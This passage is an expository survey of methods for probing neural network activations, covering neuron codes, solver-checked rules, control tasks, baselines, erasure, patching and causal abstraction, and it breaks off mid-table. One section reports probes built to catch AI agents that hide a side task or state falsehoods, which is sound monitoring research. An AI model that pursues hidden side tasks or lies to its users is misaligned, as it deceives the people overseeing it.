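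Measures of sparsity differ depending on whether one counts the share of neurons a model needs for each token or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent limit on extra loss to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

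These findings make single neurons a better place to start a search than they seemed in 2023. Testing larger sets is still necessary because a feature may be spread across several neurons, and the findings mostly concern how many features each neuron represents.

### A feature coded by several neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network small enough to show how features can spread over shared neurons. The network takes a string of 128 bits and decides whether it contains four 1s in a row. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The strings typically had six 1s, all within a stretch of eight positions. After training on 10,000 strings labelled only "yes" or "no", the network classified 99 percent of new strings correctly.

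A run of four can start at any of 125 positions. Adler and colleagues assigned each run a code, which is a set of hidden neurons, and they took the codes directly from the weights. A neuron belongs to the code for a run if it has positive weights on all four of the run's positions and its activation pushes the output towards "yes". Every such neuron also had a negative bias, so it computes something close to AND. With four weights of 1 and a bias of −3, for example, a neuron would compute

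ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

which is 1 if all four bits are ones and 0 otherwise.

The codes averaged about 13 neurons each, all drawn from the same 70. Each of these neurons belongs to about 23 codes on average, so a single active neuron is consistent with many runs. Any two codes share only 2.35 neurons on average, so a complete code nearly always identifies its run.

To read the hidden layer, Adler and colleagues counted a run as present only if every neuron in its code was active enough, with an allowance for other ones in the string that might lower the activation. They repeated this for 50 trained networks, with 2,000 test strings each:

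| | Network's own output | Reading the codes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Missed runs | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Exact set of runs correct | not an output | 82.6% |

Reading the codes gave the correct yes-or-no answer over 92 percent of the time. Many of the mistakes in the exact set were near misses, such as finding only one of the two runs in a row of five ones.

The training labels never indicated where a run was, and the reading procedure has no weights trained on labels, so it cannot have learned the positions itself. It is less accurate than the network partly because it ignores the neurons that push the output towards "no". It also relies on weights that connect directly to the input bits. Adler and colleagues propose a way to extend it to deeper networks, but an important step is still unsolved.

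The overlap occurs even when there are enough neurons to avoid it. In another of Adler and colleagues' networks, 16 hidden neurons had to detect eight pairs of inputs. Each pair could have had two neurons of its own, but gradient descent produced overlapping codes, and one neuron helped detect four pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that this happens because overlapping solutions outnumber solutions without overlap. Their explanation need not contradict Cammarata's account of language models, where concepts can be related to one another. The pairs in this task were random, so a neuron that detected one pair had no related pairs to add.

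### Neuron rules that a solver can check

A code amounts to a rule: if all these neurons are active, the run is present. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that learns rules of this type from data and then tries to prove them. In the simplest version, a rule lists some neurons that must be on (above zero) and some that must be off:

N₁ > 0 and N₄ > 0 and N₇ ≤ 0  ⇒  P

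Here P is a property of the network's output, such as "the network classifies the image as a 2".

The tool records which neurons are on for each training input, labels each input by whether P holds, and fits a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons, and the tool keeps only the paths whose training inputs all have the same label. So far this is an ordinary probe that uses a decision tree as its decoder.

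Gopinath and colleagues give an example from a network that reads handwritten digits. A rule with 15 on-or-off conditions fitted 917 training images, and the network correctly classified all of them as 2s. It did the same for only 94.66 percent of the new images that met those conditions, so the rule does not hold in general.

To prove a rule, the tool calls a solver, a program that analyzes the network's equations instead of running the network on examples. For each of the nine other digits, the solver searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a higher score for that digit than for 2. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists for any of the nine digits, the network cannot confuse an input that meets the conditions with another digit, which proves the rule.

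The proof covers only a box bounded by the lowest and highest values that each pixel and each neuron took among the rule's training examples. An image outside the box could meet the rule's conditions and still break the rule. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, first to the neuron values of one example and then to that single input, where the proof is certain to succeed. How much a "proved" rule guarantees therefore depends on the region, which may be as small as one input.

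A proof covers every input in its region, including those nobody would think to test, whereas test accuracy only estimates how often the rule holds for inputs from the same source as the test set. But a solver needs the property as a formula, such as the network's own prediction or the carry in a small network that adds digits. We have no such formula for "the image contains a pedestrian", so we can only test a rule for it.

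*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) tested rules that predict features of the input from conditions on neurons' exact values. On handwritten digits, inputs that met a rule's conditions had the feature 99.6 percent of the time (the rule's precision). But the best rule for each feature needed about 23 conditions and covered on average only 60 percent of the inputs that had the feature (the recall). On images of lymphoma, precision was 99.4 percent and recall 46 percent. For "contains a circle", which is true of 0, 6, 8 and 9, recall was only 30 percent, probably because different digits satisfy it in different ways and a single path through the decision tree captures few of them.

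High precision in training may not carry over to new images. Formica and colleagues report that in the original study, which used only 450 images of airport runways, a rule for the absence of skid marks had perfect precision in training and zero precision on the test images.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest set

No efficient algorithm can replace trial and error by computing the smallest set of neurons that matters for every network, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove this in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They call a set of neurons sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most u neurons exists is NP-hard, even if the set only has to reproduce the output on one given input.

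One of their proofs starts from a known hard problem, which is to find k points in a diagram that are all linked to one another. They turn the diagram into a network with one neuron for each point, one for each link and two more. The weights are set up so that the network has a sufficient set of size

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

exactly when the diagram has k points that are all linked. For k = 3, this is three links, three points and the two extra neurons, or eight in all. An efficient way to find small sufficient sets would therefore also solve the original problem.

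*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding a set of neurons that reproduces a network's behaviour is hard even in shallow networks, and that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee even a good approximation. Finding a set that works on all inputs is harder still than finding one for a single input. This helps explain why a set that reproduces the behaviour on a test dataset often fails on other inputs.

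One easier problem is to find single neurons that exceed a threshold on every input with a concept and stay below it on every input without the concept. This only requires checking each neuron in turn. Another is to find a sufficient set of neurons that includes at least one whose removal breaks it. If a researcher removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, the set just before the change has this property, though it may contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which delete parts one by one, solve this easier problem.

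These theorems concern sets that reproduce behaviour, not sets from which a probe can read a feature, but choosing the best k neurons for a linear probe is also hard in general. The results are for the worst case, so real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can usually say that a small set of neurons works, but not that it is the smallest.

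### Layers and token positions

Most studies begin with a separate linear probe for each layer, all at one token position. This shows which layers a feature can be read from, but each probe uses only its own layer's activations. Averaging the probes' scores reduces some of their individual errors but doesn't combine information across layers within any probe. A single probe trained on the layers' concatenated vectors can do this, which was necessary to read the beliefs in RRXOR.

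Averaging the token vectors lets a probe use information from every position, but it dilutes a feature that is visible at only a few. In a text of 200 tokens, a signal at a single token shrinks to 1/200 of its size. Scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score avoids this dilution but produces more false alarms. If each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, a text of 200 tokens has an 18 percent chance of at least one.

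An attention probe learns where to look. It has two trained vectors, q and w. The first gives every token vector hₜ a weight, and the second reads the weighted average:

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ),  score = w · Σₜ αₜhₜ

If q·hₜ is 8 at the informative token and 0 at the other 199, that token gets 94 percent of the weight. The weights depend on the activations, so the probe can find the informative token wherever it occurs in a text.

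Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, extend this idea to the whole grid of layers and positions. They trained probes to detect statements that a model knows to be false, and tested them on AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. Their axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. For 100 tokens and six layers, this takes about 64,000 comparisons, instead of the 360,000 needed to compare every cell of the grid with every other.

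They compared four designs by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen step of the side task above a randomly chosen innocent step. All of them used six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth. The gap between the designs was largest on Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model:

| Probe | Positions | How it combines layers | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
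| Linear ensemble | Last token | Averages separate probes' scores | 0.89 |
| Two-layer network ensemble | Last token | Averages separate probes' scores | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Last question and answer | Joins layers, then uses averages and covariances over tokens | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | Last question and answer | Attends across tokens, then layers | 0.98 |

Going from 0.89 to 0.98 reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11 to 2 percent. Part of the gain came from more flexible decoders, since the two-layer networks read the same activations as the linear probes. The covariance probe matched the much more flexible axial probe, which suggests that reading more of the grid also helped. But on the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether Kimi K3 was the exception because it keeps its earlier reasoning in its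 context. They ruled that out and did not find another explanation.

The single-position probes may have done so well because Hollinsworth and colleagues gave them a good position to read from. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" together with an answer, and the probes read the activations there. By then the model can have gathered the relevant information from the whole transcript. Rewording the question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with two billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with nine billion or more. For a small model, choosing where to read can therefore matter more than using a more elaborate probe.

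### Accidental cues in a larger set

Each activation added to a probe's input makes overfitting easier. A linear probe that reads more activations than it has training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Dalton's probes already read more activations than they had training examples, and joining several layers would have made this worse. The grid probes' performance was still rising when Hollinsworth and colleagues had used all of their training transcripts, about 153,000.

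Testing a probe on new examples can reveal that it has only memorised noise, but not that it relies on a cue shared by the training and test examples. If a researcher extended Dalton's observation set from the question to the written answer, probes for the result digits would score much higher because the digits would be in the text. The higher score would not show whether Olmo had computed the digits before it began to write. Similarly, if false statements in a dataset tend to be longer than true ones, a probe that reads every token has more chances to pick up the length.

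To guard against such cues, Hollinsworth and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false cases and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added transcripts it had not written, so that a probe could not rely on authorship. They also scored each transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then took the difference, which removes the effect of any irrelevant property that raises both scores equally. The agents' tasks differed greatly from the training transcripts, so a cue found only in the training data could not have produced the higher scores on Kimi K3.

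An easier check, used for the patches in Sokoban, is to enlarge a baseline's observation set too and see whether its score rises as much.

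## Baselines that separate the network's work from the probe's

A linear probe that labels 97 percent of words with the correct part of speech may be reading information the network has computed. It could also score that high because it has memorised each word's usual part of speech, or because the property is so plain in the input that almost any processing preserves it. Researchers test these explanations by changing the network's weights, the labels or the probe's input, and measuring how far the score falls.

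### An untrained network of the same shape

One control keeps the network's architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and repeats the whole analysis. Random weights destroy little of the information in the input. A random linear map with enough outputs roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so a probe can still separate groups that were far apart. Random nonlinear units also add new functions of the input, so the AND of two features can become linearly readable by chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched single dimensions of three language models for features. Its scores were 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between token vectors that survive random projections.

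A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug molecules step by step. Linear probes on its activations for 32,054 molecules predicted a standard measure of drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for an untrained copy of the network. Across all eleven properties they tested, training raised the score by at most 0.036. Each property is determined by the atoms and bonds that the network receives as input, and even random weights preserve much of that information.

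Despite this result, training must have changed something, because only the trained network produces good molecules that chemists can make. The probes could not detect the change because they tested properties that were readable without training.

Probes can also score almost equally well on trained and untrained networks for different reasons. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The probes identified parts of speech with 96.6 percent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent from an untrained network that received the same word vectors as input. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had found that untrained networks fell sharply behind trained ones when the probes had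 fewer training examples. Probes also identified neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from trained ones. These results suggest that probes on untrained networks succeeded largely by memorising words, which takes many examples.

If a probe does score much higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, as in Othello, training has made the feature easier to read, though perhaps only incidentally. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those networks' activations.

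How large a difference should count is a statistical question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found social emotions in a dead fish. It proposes running the same analysis on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 untrained networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Resetting only one block of layers tests whether that block matters. Randomly rotating the activations removes any special role of individual neurons but preserves everything an ordinary linear probe can read.

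### Labels that only the probe could learn

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the activations and the feature. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats guessing on new examples, the experiment has a flaw, such as test examples that leaked into training. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on networks trained on three algorithmic tasks: the parity of a string of bits, nested brackets, and the product of a series of permutations of three objects. It shuffled the labels of whole sequences, so each position kept its usual mix of labels. The control probes were right 50, 24 and 18 percent of the time, no better than guessing from position alone. Probes trained on the true labels scored between 94 and 100 percent.

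Training a probe on random labels cannot show that the probe is too weak to do the task itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained an attention probe to predict the final answers that DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, gave to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right 88 percent of the time, against 32 percent for a linear probe. An identical attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that its probes read out information instead of computing the answer themselves. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe trained on random labels learns nothing about the answers and would fail on new questions no matter how much it could compute with real labels.

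Hewitt and Liang wanted arbitrary labels that a probe could learn. In their control task, each distinct word receives a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can label new sentences correctly, but only by recognising each word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

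The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise most of the arbitrary tags, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. The untrained network nearly matched the accuracy of ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity with linear probes was lower, at 20.6 compared with 31.4.

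The most selective probe may miss information that the network represents. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent and a simpler probe scored 89.0 percent. The hidden-layer probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0 percent, but some of the information it found may be in ELMo in a form that the simpler probe cannot read.

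Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a trained prompt, which scored 74 percent on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real tags. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a pretrained model's representations cannot help with random labels.

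Even high selectivity can be misleading for an algorithmic feature, such as the carry in addition. One could build a control task for the carry by giving each of the 100 pairs of units digits a fixed random label. A linear probe on a layer that only keeps the two digits can read the carry but cannot reproduce most random labelings. The probe would be highly selective even though the network had not done any addition.

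Belinkov notes that control tasks work best for properties of single words. For other properties, the control has to match whatever shortcut the data offer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Copying works more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. As a control, the paper shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detected more than position.

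### Counting the bits

Accuracy measures how well a probe does in the end, but not how hard the task was to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both by treating the labels as a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ) to the true label yᵢ given the activations hᵢ, Alice can send all the labels in about −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits. The total code length must also account for the probe, since Bob does not start with a trained one.

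In the online version, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

In a made-up example with 100 yes-or-no labels, the probe guesses the first 10, which take 10 bits to encode. If it then gives the true label a probability of 0.8 for the next 30 examples and 0.95 for the last 60, these take 9.7 and 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. A probe that is still guessing on the middle 30 but catches up for the last 60 needs about 44 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the one that learned from fewer examples has the shorter code.

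Encoding the real part-of-speech labels given ELMo's first layer took 96 kilobits, while encoding the control labels took 515. The probe's accuracy differed much less, at 97.5 percent on the real labels and 91.9 percent on the control labels. With the word vectors that ELMo starts from, the probe was more accurate on the control task, but the control labels still took more bits to encode, 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the control task, but none encoded the control labels in fewer bits than the real ones.

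Their other version of the code also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in describing the labels. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units when the probe predicted real parts of speech from ELMo's first layer, but 272 and 260 for the control task.

Description length also makes comparisons with untrained networks more informative. In a second set of experiments, a probe for parts of speech reached 97.8 percent accuracy on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7 percent on a randomised one, but encoding the labels took 53 percent more bits with the randomised layer. A short code still does not show that the network computed the feature. If a layer keeps both units digits, a linear probe needs few examples to learn the carry, so the code is short before the network has done any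 addition.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A raw-input baseline trains a decoder directly on the input, or on a simple summary of it, without the network. A S and colleagues predicted drug-likeness from standard chemical descriptors with an R² of 0.61, slightly higher than from SynFlowNet's activations. When they tested on molecules whose core structures were absent from training, the descriptors' score fell to 0.57, below the activations' score.

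In *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, Pranjal Garg turns such baselines into a scale. Let F be the feature, X the full input, and B some simpler information about the input, chosen to fit the question. The floor is the best R² that any decoder can reach from B, and the ceiling is the best it can reach from X:

floor = 1 − E[Var(F | B)] / Var(F)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(F | X)] / Var(F)

Here E[Var(F | B)] is the variance of F that remains, on average, once B is known. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the probe's share of it is

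share = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categorical features, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The true floor is usually unknown, so Garg estimates it by training several kinds of decoder on B and selecting the best.

In the Othello analysis, B says whether a disc was ever placed on a square, by which player and how long ago. This describes the board as it would be if no disc were ever flipped. From it, a decoder identifies 81 percent of squares correctly as mine, theirs or empty. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe on Othello-GPT scored 98.6 percent, so its share is

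(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

Garg reports 92 percent, presumably from unrounded figures. The linear probe has therefore recovered nearly everything that the flips add.

When squares are labeled black, white or empty, the baseline accuracy is 80 percent. The linear probe scored only 74 percent, so its share of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy is −30 percent, and its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe scored 89 percent, a share of 45 percent. Against a weaker baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position, the same nonlinear probe has a share of 72 percent. A share therefore means little without knowing what information the baseline uses.

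Garg also reanalysed published probes on language models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents where places are and when people lived or works appeared. Garg's floor uses only short runs of letters from each name:

| Feature | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
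| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling explains much of the worldwide result, but the probes do much better than spelling alone. In New York, where names often contain a borough or a number, they do barely any better. These shares are approximate. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate the true ceiling, and this makes positive shares too low. A better decoder for the spelling could raise the floor and reduce the shares.

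Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of statements along a direction in their activations. How well wording alone predicts truth varies greatly between datasets. A decoder that sees only the wording reaches 97 to 99 percent accuracy on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a probe trained and tested on them shows little about whether the network represents truth. On statements about cities, the decoder does no better than chance. Testing probes on a different dataset from the one they were trained on is more informative. Probes trained on the number statements scored 97 percent on Spanish–English translations, where the wording decoder scored 49. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 96 to 99 percent on negated translations, compared with a baseline of 50.

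Two other transfers went badly. A wording decoder trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right only 7 percent of the time, as expected if it had learned much the same cue, while the probe on the 70-billion model was right 55 percent of the time. In the transfer from cities to negated cities, the wording decoder scored 35 percent, the 13-billion model's probe 75 percent, and the 70-billion model's probe 37 percent, which is no better than chance. Garg does not calculate shares for floors this far below chance.

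Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chatbot's activations reveal the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their best probes scored 94 to 98 percent, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92 to 98. Language models playing the users wrote the conversations to display these attributes, so the comparison cannot show whether the chatbot represents its users. Because the word-based classifier left so little room for improvement, small differences in accuracy also cause large swings in the share of that room the probes gained, from 27 percent for gender to −24 percent for education.

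Garg's method also helps explain why scores change when the data change. In one experiment, transformers estimated an effect from several simulated studies, and a probe read a quantity that depends on how much the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The share rose slightly, from 78 to 82 percent. Conditional probing, an earlier method, measures how much a probe gains when it receives the activations in addition to B. That gain halved, which on its own would have suggested that the network's representation had got worse.

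Probes can also recover similar shares of the headroom when their scores are very different. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a measure of how much genes vary between cells. The R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the shares were 57 and 52 percent. In a chemistry model, probes recovered 69 and 82 percent of the headroom for the energies of two molecular orbitals. In recordings from an animal's brain, the shares were 72 and 53 percent for the two components of the force on its hand after a push.

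An untrained network is needed even with a floor, because the floor limits only the information in the baseline. If the activations preserve the full list of moves, a flexible probe on them could still compute which discs flip itself. An untrained Othello-GPT tests that possibility, and nonlinear probes on it did badly.

### How many labelled examples a probe needs

No single number works for every probe. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to plan a comparison between two probes. A researcher runs a small pilot study, takes half the difference between the scores as the permitted error ε, and solves a standard bound for the number of training examples n:

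ε = √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of possible probes and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 4,096 activations, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁸, about 40,000 examples are needed. A difference half as large would require four times as many.

The formula doesn't guarantee that 40,000 examples are enough, because Zhu and colleagues undercount the possible probes. They count 2³² × 4,097, but 4,097 weights of 32 bits each have (2³²)^4097 combinations. With that count, the formula requires about 73 million examples. Such bounds cover the worst case, however, and in their experiments the recommended datasets always gave more than an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the probes.

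More labels can make a probe's score harder to interpret, because they let the probe memorise more. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences increased selectivity for parts of speech.

A researcher studying a rare behaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples but very few of the behaviour itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. A likely reason is that more negatives cover more of the variation in ordinary activations, so the probe relies less on accidental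 features of a few positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the positives with this generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the generator's style. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, though not at every step up in size. The gains from extra negatives did not transfer reliably. When the email probes were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but reduced the share of spam caught by about 3 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

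## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can beat every baseline and still read a feature that the network doesn't use to produce its answers. An intervention can test for this if it has a specific predicted effect. For example, removing the carry from 47 + 38 should change the network's answer from 85 to 75. A general drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a network makes its answers worse.

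### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention removes the information that a probe relies on. Let w be a linear probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Replacing the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

makes the probe's weighted sum zero on every input. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), for example, the weighted sum is 2. The new activations are (0.8, −0.6), and their weighted sum is 0.

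Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same feature. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, erases its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The network then runs its remaining layers on the altered activations. Elazar and colleagues used this procedure for amnesic probing, which measures how much worse a language model does its task once a feature is gone. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that they compared this drop in performance with the drop caused by a random projection that left the same number of dimensions.

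Erasing a feature from the activations and measuring the network's performance again can mislead whether or not performance drops. If it doesn't drop, the feature may have survived in a form that linear probes cannot detect. For example, a feature stored as the XOR of two independent bits would survive, because a linear probe finds no direction to erase.

If the network does worse, the erasure may have damaged another feature. In the layer that writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probe vector (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly. Erasing that direction turns the vector for a cat, (1, 0), into (0.5, 0.5), which is the vector for something half happy. A drop in performance could then come from the false "happy" signal. Harding suggests also training probes for other features and checking that the intervention leaves their outputs nearly unchanged. This takes little compute, because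 the extra probes need no further runs of the network.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's next-token loss is especially sensitive to changes along a probe's directions, without editing any activations. The gradient of the loss shows how it would respond to a tiny change in each activation. They compute the share of this gradient along the probe's directions, compare it with the share expected for random directions, and correct for a control task. In two models from Pythia, a family of open language models, this measure usually peaked before the steepest rise in probe scores and often fell again while the scores stayed high. A high value means that small changes along the probe's directions affect the loss, but not that they do so in the way the feature's role predicts.

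### Swapping activations between two runs

Patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones it produced on a different input. The researcher runs the network on a donor input and stores some of its activations. The researcher then runs the network on a source input, overwrites the activations at the same place with the stored ones, and continues the run from there. Patching is less likely than erasure to produce activations unlike any that the network normally produces.

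Suppose the source is 47 + 38 and the donor is 42 + 31. Replacing the whole residual stream at the "=" token late in the network might change the answer to 73, the donor's answer. That would show only that the vector contains whatever determines the answer. If the patch transferred the carry and nothing else, the answer should be 75, which is wrong for both sums. Getting 75 would be much better evidence that the network represents the carry separately.

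Researchers can also isolate a feature by choosing donor and source inputs that differ only in that feature. Even patching the whole vector then tests only that difference. But no two sums differ only in the carry, because the carry depends on the digits. Harding points out that such pairs are hard to construct outside simple settings. The method also assumes that the network represented the feature correctly in the donor run, which choosing the inputs carefully doesn't guarantee.

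### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single features to whole algorithms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level cause of a network's output, because they can see all the arithmetic, but lack a simpler account that is still faithful to it. In causal abstraction, an algorithm is a faithful account of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on the matching parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe patching and erasure as tests of very simple algorithms with only a few variables.

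The algorithm has to be a list of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. For 47 + 38, one variable is the carry c, and the tens digit is 4 + 3 + c. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on 47 + 38 but gives c the value it has for a second sum, the donor. If the donor is 42 + 31, c becomes 0 and the algorithm outputs 75 instead of 85. The researcher then runs the network on 47 + 38, replaces the activations thought to represent c with those from the donor, and checks whether the network also outputs 75.

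To do this, one has to know which part of the network matches c. Distributed alignment search, the method that served as the reference for the Mess3 probes, finds it by training. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. A matrix R rotates the activations into new coordinates, and the first k of these stand for the variable. For each pair of inputs, the method takes the first k coordinates from the donor and the rest from the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish:

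h′ = Rᵀ [first k entries of R·h(donor), remaining entries of R·h(source)]

Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's outputs after the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score on new pairs is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the swap / all test pairs

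An IIA of 100 percent means that the network responded to every tested swap as the algorithm did. The meaning of a lower value depends on which pairs were tested. If the source and donor have the same carry in half the pairs, the output should not change in those pairs, so a swap with no effect would score 50 percent on a network that adds correctly.

### A quotient that the output does not read

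Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a task with an explicit formula. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit in that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 when D is 0 or 1 and 0 when D is 2, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B.

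They trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of number and base that were absent from training, the networks gave exactly the right answer 99.83 percent of the time on average. Linear probes then looked for each step of the procedure at every token position and layer, with the layers numbered from 0 to 9:

| Quantity | Best position and layer | Probe's R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
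|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
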